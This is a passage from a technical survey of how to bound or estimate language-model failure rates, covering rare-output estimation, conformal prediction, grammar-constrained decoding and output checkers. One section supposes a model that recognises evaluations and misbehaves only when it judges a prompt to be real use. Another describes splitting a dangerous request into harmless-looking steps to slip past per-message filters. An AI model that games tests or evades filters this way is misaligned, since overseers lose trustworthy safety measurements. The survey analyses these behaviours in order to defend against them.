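Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest probability among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the 70% also had rewordings in the 30%. Predicting the highest probability for entirely new requests would be a harder test.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study failures that depend on the input by estimating the probability that a model gives a particular token the highest score on a random prompt. They draw each prompt token independently, for instance from the tokens of Python code. The models always output the highest-scoring token, so the prompt is the only source of randomness.

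"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on three transformers with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each of eight distributions. The test used tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model. With that budget, ordinary sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

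Two of the methods use importance sampling on the prompts. The first calculates how much each possible input token tends to raise the target's score and draws the helpful tokens more often. It treats each position separately, so it can miss cases where two tokens matter only together. The second starts from a prompt and repeatedly proposes replacing one token. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes high-scoring prompts more common in the long run.

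The main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), estimates the target's probability without searching for a prompt that produces it. It records the model's final hidden states for n random prompts and splits each into its component along a direction that favours the target and the remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target. The whole budget would yield 65,536 hidden states, and so about 4.3 billion combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent, although it ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

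Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat a simpler method that fits a normal distribution. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones. Wu and Hilton still consider methods like QLD promising, because importance sampling has to find prompts that cause the failure, which can be harder than estimating its probability. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function give a chosen code, but estimating that code's probability is easy if you treat the codes as random.

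Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in this comparison. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and the error measure isn't defined at zero. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

Parulekar and Liu propose an error measure that works without this adjustment and a method that breaks a rare event into more common steps. If each of nine steps has a one-in-ten probability, the whole event has a probability of one in a billion. The method starts with many simulated hidden states, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. The copies follow a fitted distribution that may differ from the real one.

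When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could perform best because it usually overestimates. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest choosing a method based on which error would do more damage.

All these experiments look at a single output token from very small models, and an operator could simply block a dangerous token. The failures that worry developers, such as an agent carrying out a harmful plan, involve thousands of tokens and events outside the model. Nobody has shown that the methods work at that scale.

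### Why these are estimates and not bounds

The limit of 3/n holds whatever the model does on prompts outside the test, provided the prompts are independent draws from the right distribution. To claim a lower limit from the same number of prompts, a tester must assume more about the model or know more about how it works.

Jones and colleagues assume that the worst prompts in use continue the pattern of the ten worst test prompts. Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one prompt in 100,000 does. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including none with the phrase. The ten highest scores then come from other prompts and contain no information about the phrase, even if a line fits those scores well.

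Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but the estimate from a single run can be far too low. Suppose a model produces a particular harmful response once in 1,000 attempts, but the second model produces it only once in 10,000. A run of 500 samples from the second model has a 95% chance of missing that response. The other runs greatly overestimate its probability, which makes the average correct. The lower bound of Nazeri and colleagues avoids this problem because it adds up known probabilities.

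A rough estimate can still be useful. If a developer can tolerate a risk of one in a million and the forecast is one in 100, even an error of a factor of 50 wouldn't change the decision. But relying on such a rough forecast is risky when it is just below the limit.

### When use differs from the test

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 5% of chemistry prompts. If chemistry makes up 1% of the test, the overall failure rate is 0.15%. If it makes up 10% of real use, the rate is 0.59%, although the model hasn't changed. If no prompt is more than B times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most B times the rate in the test. With B = 10, a thousand tests without a failure support an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate in use, instead of 0.3%. No such B exists if some prompts that occur in use can't occur in the test.

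An attacker can concentrate on whatever the test covered least. Even an attacker who keeps sending the same prompt, with a one in 10,000 chance of success each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues forecast only attacks that don't adapt to the model's responses, and they leave changes in the distribution of prompts to later research.

The messages within a conversation are also not independent. Suppose a test consists of 500 conversations with 20 messages each, and a model that fails in one message of a conversation fails in all of them. If the test finds no failures, counting all 10,000 messages as independent would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. The test contains only 500 independent draws, so the correct limit is 0.6%. Drawing whole conversations, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids this mistake.

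A low failure rate per message doesn't guarantee safe conversations. If each message has at least a 99.7% chance of being safe, regardless of the earlier messages, a 50-message conversation has at least an 86% chance of being safe. This lower bound falls exponentially with the length of the conversation, so *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) looks for tighter bounds. Testing single messages doesn't establish the 99.7% figure, because it doesn't cover every conversation that could precede a message.

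*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe as a whole even though a filter approves every message. For example, someone might ask for a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking step at a time. A checker that examines each message separately would classify such a conversation as safe.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recognise evaluations. The study asked models how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to be an evaluation. These came from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one item of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would assign the higher probability to the evaluation 83% of the time,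 compared with 92% for a human baseline. More recent models may be better at this. These results don't show that models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation.

If a model does act on it, a clean test supports much less. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it takes a prompt for real use. Let s be the share of test prompts it treats as tests and m the share of real prompts it mistakes for tests. Then

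failure rate in use = failure rate in the test × (1 − m)/(1 − s).

If s = 75% and m = 25%, which is roughly what a score of 83% allows, the failure rate in use is three times the test rate, so a limit of 0.3% becomes 0.9%.

A more cautious model could make the gap much larger by misbehaving only when it is nearly certain that it is not being tested. If its ratings for test prompts and real prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, a score of 83% would let it treat 99.9% of tests as tests and still recognise about 4% of real prompts as real. The failure rate in use would then be about 41 times the rate in the test. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests without a failure would put an upper limit on the failure rate in use.

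As a possible remedy, Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution broad enough to give every prompt the model might receive in use at least a tiny probability, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output. A method that works from hidden states might detect the danger even if nobody could find a prompt that triggers it. Wu and Hilton haven't tested this proposal, and it would require a definition of catastrophe that a model couldn't satisfy by accident.

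To test single responses, testers can replay prompts recorded from real use. If the whole input is identical, including any hidden instructions from the operator, the model cannot distinguish the test from real use. Making the input identical is much harder with agents, because testers usually have to replace real files, websites and people with imitations, which the agent may detect.

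## Conformal prediction and error rates held by abstaining

Testing a model on random prompts measures how often it currently fails. Conformal prediction instead starts from an acceptable failure rate, such as 10%, and uses labelled examples to work out how cautious the system must be to stay within it. A more cautious system might give a wider range, offer several answers, delete doubtful claims or decline to answer. Besides the labelled examples, the method needs only the model's outputs and a score for each, so it works for models of any size.

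### A threshold from 99 examples

Suppose a model forecasts each day's peak electricity demand. An operator has the forecasts and the actual demand for 99 days that weren't in the training data. The operator gives each day a score, here the size of the error in megawatts, and takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold. If the threshold is 40 MW, the operator reports every new forecast as a range from 40 MW below it to 40 MW above it. The range will contain the actual demand 90% of the time.

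The reason is that, if the new day is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its still unknown score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. If it is among the 90 smallest, at most 89 old scores are below it, so it is within the threshold. If it ranks 91st or higher, at least 90 old scores are below it, so it is outside. The probability of being within the threshold, called coverage, is therefore 90/100. This doesn't depend on how good the model is, but a bad model gets a larger threshold and a less useful range.

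For n examples and a target failure rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Coverage is k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so if no scores are tied,

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 99 examples and a 10% target, these limits are 90% and 91%, and the coverage is exactly 90% because no rounding is needed. A 0.1% target needs at least 999 examples, since with fewer k would exceed n.

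The 90% is an average over possible sets of examples as well as over new days. An operator whose examples come from easy days gets a threshold that is too low. With 99 examples, the true coverage varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

### When new inputs are different

The rank argument assumes that the examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

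A heat wave after 99 mild days breaks this assumption, because the hot day is more likely than the others to have the largest error. If errors are normally distributed around zero and become twice as large in the heat, coverage falls from 90% to 59%. The operator would find out only by comparing later forecasts with actual demand.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that statisticians can correct for a known shift by weighting the examples. If hot days are three times as common in use as among the examples, each hot day in the examples gets three times the weight of a day whose type is equally common in both. But weighting cannot correct for a type of day that is missing from the examples.

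### Several responses, at least one acceptable

A forecast can be given as a range, but nobody can list every acceptable version of a text. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) instead samples responses until the set probably contains a good one. The method discards responses that the model gave a low probability or that nearly repeat an earlier one. It stops sampling when a confidence score for the set is high enough, or after 20 draws.

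The method tries many combinations of the three thresholds on labelled examples and keeps only those for which a binomial test, corrected for the number of combinations tried, rules out a failure rate above the target. With 95% confidence over the choice of examples, at least the promised share of new prompts then gets a set containing an acceptable response. This guarantee leaves an operator much less exposed to an unlucky draw of examples.

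The tasks were writing chest X-ray reports, summarizing news and answering trivia questions, and the models had up to 13 billion parameters. Average failure rates stayed within the targets. Sometimes no combination passes, and the method returns no valid setting. For instance, if each draw had an independent 10% chance of being acceptable, it would take 22 draws to have a 90% chance of getting at least one acceptable draw, which is more than the limit.

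The user still has to find the acceptable response. For X-ray reports, this search may use up the time that the model was supposed to save the radiologist. Quach and colleagues partly address this by also selecting individual sentences, with a stated probability that all the selected sentences are correct.

An output counts as "acceptable" if it passes a chosen test, even if the test misses errors. In the news task, a summary passes if its wording overlaps enough with a human-written one, so a summary with a false detail could pass. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests can accept incomplete or misleading responses.

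### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return a single response, which they first make less specific until it is probably correct. GPT-4 writes a response and splits it into claims. In the main version, each claim's score is how many of five other responses to the same prompt contain it. The software deletes all claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a text.

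Suppose four claims score 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the one that scores 2 is false. The threshold must be above 2 to remove it, which also removes the true claim that scores 1. For each labelled response, the researchers find the lowest threshold that leaves no false claim. With 99 labelled responses, they use the 90th smallest of these thresholds to filter new responses. By the rank argument, at least 90% of new responses then contain no false claim, although a response left with no claims also counts as correct.

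Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 responses by hand for each of three datasets:

- For biographies, the share without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter removed about half the claims.
- For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, at the cost of about a quarter of the claims.
- For mathematics problems, it rose by a similar amount, at the cost of about 10% of the claims, which here are steps in a solution.

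In a biography of a Canadian journalist, the filter deleted his date and place of birth and a claim about prize nominations, but kept the name of his newspaper and what he covered for it. When the researchers repeatedly split the 50 examples into halves, one to set the threshold and one to test it, the measured rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 examples at a time.

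Later methods are designed to lose less text. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) trains the claim scores for reasoning problems. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* calibrates the distribution that responses are sampled from instead of filtering finished responses.

### The average request and this request

All these guarantees hold on average over requests. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and 97% of the filtered answers to them are correct, while 20% are hard and only 62% of the filtered answers to them are correct. The average is 90%, which meets the guarantee, but a user who sends only hard requests gets a wrong answer 38% of the time.

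If the target error rate is α, a group that makes up a share w of all requests can have a failure rate as high as α/w. With a 10% target, a group that makes up a fifth of requests could get wrong answers half the time, and one that makes up a tenth could get them every time. Statisticians call a guarantee that holds on average over all requests "marginal coverage" and a guarantee for the particular input "conditional coverage".

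Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, allowing up to three false claims per biography. When they used a single threshold for everyone, biographies of people whose pages were viewed less often exceeded that limit more often.

No method can give a useful 90% guarantee for every individual request without assumptions about how errors vary between requests. A new request is usually not among the labelled examples, so the examples would be the same whether the model is always right or always wrong about it. A method that must work in both cases can't rely on the model's answer, so at least 90% of the time it would have to give a range that includes every possible value, or delete every claim. A useful guarantee for one request therefore has to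 assume that the model makes similar errors on similar requests, and someone has to decide what counts as similar.

A method can guarantee coverage for each of several groups. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of such compromises between marginal and conditional coverage. Cherian and colleagues' method varies the threshold with features of the request, and each group the user names in advance meets the target separately. In the biography test, this brought the failure rate close to the target for both famous and obscure people. The filter deleted more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

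If a user's requests are all hard, the remedy is to calibrate on labelled requests of that kind. Collecting enough of them can be expensive. If 2% of medical questions are about rare diseases, a random sample of 5,000 contains only about 100 such questions. The new guarantee is still an average, now over questions about rare diseases, and the filter may delete most of each answer.

Cherian and colleagues also found that, on medical questions, a filter set at a fixed 90% level kept an average of 24% of the claims with the original scores and 39% with scores trained for the purpose. They therefore propose lowering the level for each answer until about 70% of its claims remain, and telling the user that level. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% level removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% level kept almost all of it. The stated levels, mostly between 50%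 and 85%, closely matched how often the answers had no errors.

GPT-3.5 labeled each claim in this test by comparing it with a reference answer, and a language model had written many of the reference answers. The guarantee therefore applies to agreement with those answers, which may be medically wrong.

### Selecting outputs to trust

Another approach leaves the outputs unchanged and selects the ones a user can rely on. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) guarantees that the false discovery rate, the average share of selected outputs that are bad, is at most α.

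They use part of the labelled data to train a simple classifier that predicts whether an output is good, from features such as how much 20 answers to the same question agree. With the rest, they calculate for each new output

p = (1 + number of bad labelled outputs that the classifier rates at least as highly) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of labelled outputs in that part. A low p means that few bad outputs looked this good. Suppose there are 100 new outputs and the target is 10%. The software can select 30 of them if all 30 have a p of at most 3%. Even if all 100 outputs were bad, only about three would be expected to have such a low p by chance, and three out of 30 is 10%.

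On trivia questions with a 5% target, this procedure selected about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. A few hundred labelled examples were enough. When Gui and colleagues instead accepted every answer that the model gave a high enough probability of being correct, they accepted too many bad answers.

They also tested the procedure on chest X-ray reports, where it found a smaller share of the good outputs. A program compared each report with the radiologist's on 14 labels. A report counted as good if at least 12 matched, so a selected report could be wrong on two labels and still count as good.

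The average includes batches in which the procedure selects nothing, which count as having no errors. If half of all batches are like this, up to 20% of the selected outputs in the other half could be bad on average, even with a 10% target. A doctor who receives one selected report doesn't get a 90% guarantee for that report either.

### How often a model must decline

A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Let μ be the model's error rate when it always answers, α the highest acceptable error rate among the answers it gives, and p the share of requests it answers. The answered requests contribute at most αp to μ, and the declined ones at most 1 − p, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). This gives

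share declined ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte (2026) calculates this minimum for several tasks in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, using a target error rate of 10%. A 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names in news text has an error rate of 24%, so it must decline at least 15.6% of requests. A 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42% must decline at least 35.6%. On one set of trivia questions, the average error rate is 80% and the minimum is 78%. A developer can calculate this minimum before calibrating anything.

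Reaching the minimum requires a confidence score that separates errors from correct answers almost perfectly, and real scores are much worse. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. With targets of 20% or lower, the best of three statistical methods certified a threshold in only 80 of them.

Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target. The error rate among the answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A rule that adjusts the threshold after each answer did no better. As printed, however, this rule lowers the confidence required for an answer when errors are frequent and raises it when they are rare, which is backwards, so the result is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds. A separate monitor that received the correct answer to every request certified none of the 16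 cases, so feedback can at least prevent a false guarantee.

### Cascades and agents

Some services send each request to a cheap model and pass it on to a better one if the first model's answer is too uncertain. One such design accepts an answer when the conformal set contains only that answer. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 90 of 100 requests, and 50 sets contain a single answer. All ten misses could be among those 50, so 20% of the accepted answers could be wrong. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) makes the general point that such coverage guarantees don't measure how much each stage's accepted errors add to the total.

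Conformal prediction is harder still to apply to agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's earlier decisions change the situations it faces later, so its steps are not exchangeable. Whether a step was right may also depend on how the whole task turns out.

For an agent with a fixed number of steps, the probability that at least one step fails is no more than the sum of the steps' failure probabilities (the union bound). If each of ten steps fails at most 1% of the time, at least one fails in at most 10% of runs, however the failures are related. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) builds on this bound and notes that it is too pessimistic when steps tend to fail together. A 1% target for each step requires at least 99 labelled examples of that step, taken from complete runs so that they reflect the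 effects of earlier steps.

A developer can also treat each complete run as one example, as when testing whole conversations. The rank argument then applies if the tasks are exchangeable and neither the agent nor its surroundings change. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* cites several methods from 2025 and 2026 that calibrate when to reject an agent's run or when to end a model's reasoning. Labelling a run may take a lot of work, since someone has to check everything the agent did.

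### An optimiser that chooses the action

Labelled data can also be used to restrict what a system does. *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026; method first published April 2025) describes a method in which an optimiser chooses the final action. The AI model proposes candidates, a second model classifies each as safe or unsafe, and the optimiser picks the best candidate whose estimated probability of being unsafe is below a limit. If none qualifies, the system takes a default action, such as refusing to answer. The guarantee holds only if this default is safe.

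The probability comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose tests show that the classifier passes 2% of harmful responses and 90% of harmless ones. If 5% of all responses are harmful, the probability that a response is harmful after passing is

0.02 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.12%.

If 20% are harmful, it is 0.55%. With a limit of 0.5%, the optimiser could use the response in the first case but not in the second. The user has to supply this starting percentage, and a wrong guess can invalidate the guarantee. The result is also an average over all responses that pass.

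Kim and colleagues use the same labelled data for training and testing, so they deliberately overestimate the risk. They count a test example as an error if a small change in the classifier's scores would have led to one. This step assumes that similar inputs produce similar scores and that the data cover the inputs the system receives in use.

In a simulated navigation task, the system had three collisions in 10 million actions, while a standard method with equal performance had between 1,000 and 3,000. The labelled data consisted of 10 million simulated examples. In a text experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote 16 candidate responses to each prompt. The system did better than this model alone, but was only about as good as one of two simpler versions that only filtered out responses classified as unsafe. Another model supplied the safety labels.

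Kim and colleagues' bound on the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/α²ᵈ, where α is the limit on both kinds of classification error and d is the number of dimensions of the input. With ten dimensions, halving α multiplies the bound by about a million. The amount actually needed may be far smaller, but the bound is not very reassuring for text, which is usually represented as a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They also concede that attacks unlike anything in the labelled data could invalidate the guarantee, and suggest continuously adding new examples.

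## Making outputs satisfy a constraint by construction or by checking

Engineers can also build a system that never releases an output that violates a constraint, whatever the model does. Software can block forbidden tokens while the model writes, move proposed numbers back within their limits, or check a finished output and replace it if it fails. These methods work for models of any size because they don't depend on predicting the model. But they need a constraint defined formally enough for a program to apply, and many harms have no such definition.

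### Filtering tokens with a grammar

Suppose an airline's software needs replies of the form {"refund": 120}, with a whole number of euros. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts have this form. In constrained decoding, a parser reads the text so far before each step and lists the tokens the grammar allows next. The software sets the probability of every other token to 0 and scales up the rest so they add up to 1. The model can therefore write only digits for the amount.

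*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that grammar-constrained decoding works with any decoding rule but needs access to the next-token probabilities. Customers of a commercial model can therefore use it only if the provider offers it.

The filter ensures that every finished reply has the right form, whatever the prompt, even if an attacker wrote it. Without the filter, any text would be possible. But the guarantee covers only the form, so the reply {"refund": 950} is valid even if the airline owes the customer €120.

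An unfinished reply has no such guarantee, because the filter ensures only that the text can still become valid. If the model is writing 120 but reaches its token limit after `{"refund": 12`, the reply doesn't parse. Software that repairs it by adding the missing bracket would pay €12 instead of €120, so it is safer to treat the reply as a failure. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that a filter that avoids only immediate errors assumes that at least one permitted token always remains. That assumption can fail, and the software then has to backtrack.

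A model's tokens also don't always match a grammar's symbols. For example, a model might normally write a quotation mark and a colon as one token. If a filter permits them only as separate tokens, the model has to write the same text with tokens it wouldn't normally use. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) finds that such mismatches can significantly lower accuracy, and presents a filter that avoids them with little or no loss of speed. Software also has to prepare each grammar before use, and the method in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) does this about 18 times as fast as existing methods.

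### How filtering changes the choice of outputs

Suppose a model begins its reply with opening A 60% of the time and with opening B 40% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations of A are valid, while all of its continuations of B are. Both openings can lead to a valid reply, so the filter permits both, and the model still picks A 60% of the time. After A, the filter restricts the model to the rare valid continuations.

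If the model instead wrote freely and the software kept only the valid replies, valid replies beginning with A would make up 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 of all replies, and valid replies beginning with B would make up 0.4. A would then begin 0.006/0.406, or 1.5%, of the valid replies. The filter produces replies that begin with A about 40 times as often as they occur in the model's own distribution over valid replies.

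Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give an even simpler case. A grammar allows the string 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17, but step-by-step filtering gives 00000 probability 1/2.

The correction multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the probability that the model, sampling without the constraint, would go on to complete a valid text. In the example, this second probability is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Computing it exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is rarely practical.

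*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the factors by sampling, using a method called ASAp. ASAp initially assumes that every permitted opening is certain to lead to a valid output. Whenever a sample reaches an invalid continuation, ASAp subtracts the probability of that continuation, so the estimates fall towards the true values. In tests on code and other structured text, ASAp often produced outputs that were more probable under the model than those from ordinary filtering.

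ASAp has to repeat this learning for every request. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, it was up to 20 times slower than ordinary filtering, and its KL divergence from the correct distribution was larger on average. They train a small model once for each grammar. They let the language model write 1,000 replies without a filter, record the parser's state at every token, and label each reply as valid or invalid. The small model learns to predict the correction factor from the parser's state and the next token. Their method's divergence was four to five times lower than that of ordinary filtering, and it took at most 25% more time. A bad estimate can't produce an invalid reply, because the small model only reweights tokens that the filter permits.

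Letting the model write freely and discarding invalid replies samples exactly from the model's own distribution over valid replies. In the example with A and B, this takes about 2.5 attempts on average, so it may be the best choice when a model usually gets the format right. If only one reply in 1,000 is valid, it takes about 1,000 attempts on average.

### Effects on accuracy

A strict format can also prevent a model from working out the answer. Suppose someone asks whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, and the grammar permits only the replies 0 and 1. The model has to find the answer in a single forward pass, and its fixed number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) proves that no such model can solve this problem for networks of every size unless TC⁰ and NL, two classes of problems that most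 theorists believe to be different, are the same. A model that can write out intermediate steps first doesn't have this limit.

The CRANE method lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between markers that enclose a formula or an answer. In one example, the model had to write a formula for the price of a rental with some free hours. With the grammar applied throughout, it wrote a syntactically valid but wrong formula. Without a grammar, it reasoned first but then wrote a formula with invalid syntax. With CRANE, it wrote the right formula. CRANE's accuracy on sets of mathematics and logic problems was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of the other methods tested.

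A grammar can also exclude the right answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) criticises CRANE's grammar for omitting functions that some of the mathematics problems need, such as rounding, and for encouraging misuse of functions it permits. Constraining only the final answer and leaving the reasoning free improved results by up to 32% over CRANE.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that when the constraint fits the target language, a model with 2 billion parameters benefits more than one with 32 billion. This is plausible because the constraint can correct only errors of form, and a larger model probably makes fewer of them.

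### Moving numbers back within their limits

A model that outputs numbers may have to satisfy several limits at once. The two power stations from earlier, for example, must together supply 150 MW and can each produce at most 100 MW. If a network proposes 110 and 50, cutting the first station back to 100 gives a valid plan, but the same cut to a proposal of 110 and 40 leaves the total 10 MW short. Projection instead finds the nearest plan that satisfies all the constraints, which is 100 and 50 in both cases.

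When there are thousands of constraints, the software has to solve an optimisation problem for every output to find the nearest plan that satisfies them all. Faster methods approach such a plan in steps, but if they stop too early, the plan still violates a limit.

Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, avoid these repeated steps by mixing the outputs of two networks. The task network aims for the cheapest plan, and a simple formula adjusts its plan so that the total is right. The safe network is a linear rule that gives a feasible plan for every input in the domain. For the two stations, the rule could be that each supplies half the demand, which works for any demand up to 200 MW. The final output is

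(1 − α) × task plan + α × safe plan,

with the smallest α between 0 and 1 that satisfies every limit. If the task network proposes 110 and 50, the formula takes 5 MW off each station to correct the total, which gives 105 and 45. The first station is 5 MW above its limit, while the safe plan of 75 and 75 leaves it 25 MW below. So α = 5/(5 + 25), or one sixth, and the result is 100 and 50. If the task plan violates several limits, the software calculates α for each and uses the largest. Limits that both plans satisfy are never a problem, because any mixture of the two plans satisfies them as well.

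This result equals the projection because two stations with a fixed total leave only one direction to move in. With more stations, mixing can give a result further from the task network's proposal than projection would.

The guarantee depends on the rule being linear. When the input enters only the right-hand side of the constraints, as demand does here, solving a linear program gives a rule that is provably feasible for the whole domain. If the constraints' coefficients also depend on the input, the program is harder to solve. In some problems, no linear rule is feasible for the whole domain, even though every input has a feasible plan. The method doesn't cover nonlinear constraints, such as those of the full AC power-flow problem, or yes-or-no decisions.

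Constante Flores and colleagues also prove that their design can approximate as closely as desired any continuous function that satisfies the constraints, provided the two types of network are flexible enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable networks.

They tested the method on a bond-portfolio problem and on the linear power-flow problem with 14 to 200 buses. These are the results for the 118-bus grid, with demand up to 30% above or below nominal. Violations are in the study's own units.

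| Method | Extra cost: average / worst | Worst violation of a limit | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | 0% / 0% | 0 | 4.4 ms |
| Task and safe networks mixed | 1.3% / 2.0% | 0 | 2.3 ms |
| Safe network alone | 21.5% / 22.8% | 0 | 0.9 ms |
| Alternating projections | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0.018 | 124 ms |
| DC3 (repeated gradient corrections) | 2.0% / 8.1% | 1.513 | 336 ms |

The mixed network never violated a limit, and its plans cost far less than those of the safe network alone. But the solver, which always finds the best plan, was faster than the mixed network on the portfolio problem and on grids with up to 57 buses. With 200 buses, the mixed network was only about twice as fast as the solver. The method would be more useful for larger problems, which the study didn't test.

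### Checking the output and falling back

A third approach uses a checker to test the model's finished output, and the software delivers the output only if it passes. Otherwise, the software runs the model again, up to a fixed number of times, and then switches to a fallback, such as a conventional solver or a simple controller. The networks described earlier, which propose power plans with dual bounds on their cost, work this way but without repeated attempts. A checker for a formal property is usually a short program, so engineers can prove it correct more easily than they could prove anything about the model.

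If the checker makes mistakes, asking the model for another output gives the checker more chances to accept a bad one. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a hard task are good, and the checker accepts all the good attempts and 1% of the bad ones. About half of the outputs it accepts will be bad.

The checker also has to switch to the fallback controller early enough for it to work. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If the checker rejects an action only when an obstacle is 50 metres away, braking can't prevent a collision. The checker must therefore reject any action that would leave the fallback controller unable to stop the car in time, even if the action itself does no harm.

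A conservative fallback also lowers quality. If the safe network in the table took over from the mixed network 10% of the time, the average extra cost would rise from 1.3% to about 3.3%. Failures may also happen close together, for instance during a heat wave, and a solver that can handle only a few rejected plans an hour would then fall behind.

### Proofs about the steps around a language model

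*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes that a language model's outputs come with certificates that anyone can check with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The certificates apply to the computations around the model, because the model itself is too hard to verify.

One type concerns answers based on retrieved documents. A second call to a language model splits the answer into claims, and a classifier scores how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each claim. The system sends the answer only if enough claims are supported and few enough are contradicted. Lean can confirm that the software applied this rule correctly to the scores, but not that the scores are right. Koomullil lists five assumptions that Lean can't confirm, such as that the claims faithfully represent the answer, and asks operators to keep evidence for each. Koomullil tested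 the system on a public set of questions after revising the test's hypotheses several times. The system caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers.

A second type concerns an agent's actions. Before each action, the software checks conditions such as whether a file is inside a permitted folder, who owns it and how many files the agent has already deleted. After the action, it checks the result, although by then it may be too late to undo any damage.

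Koomullil tested these checks on a GPT-5 agent that managed files in an isolated environment. GPT-5 refused nearly all the malicious instructions in a preliminary test, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. The checks blocked 12 of them (67%), short of the 95% target set in advance. A list of forbidden patterns blocked five. Of the six actions that the checks missed, five were deletions within the permitted number. The other moved a recently changed file, which was allowed because the rule for moving files had no condition on age. The proofs were correct in all six cases, but the rules didn't cover everything that Koomullil considered unsafe.

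The checks blocked none of the six harmless deletions and similar actions in the test. With so few examples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, by the formula for a clean test.

### How many attempts it takes

An operator who lets a model try again needs to know how long that could take. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, consider a language model that writes a program and a verifier that checks it, in four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding facts that stay true throughout each loop, and completing the proof. If every attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, or eight attempts when δ = 0.5.

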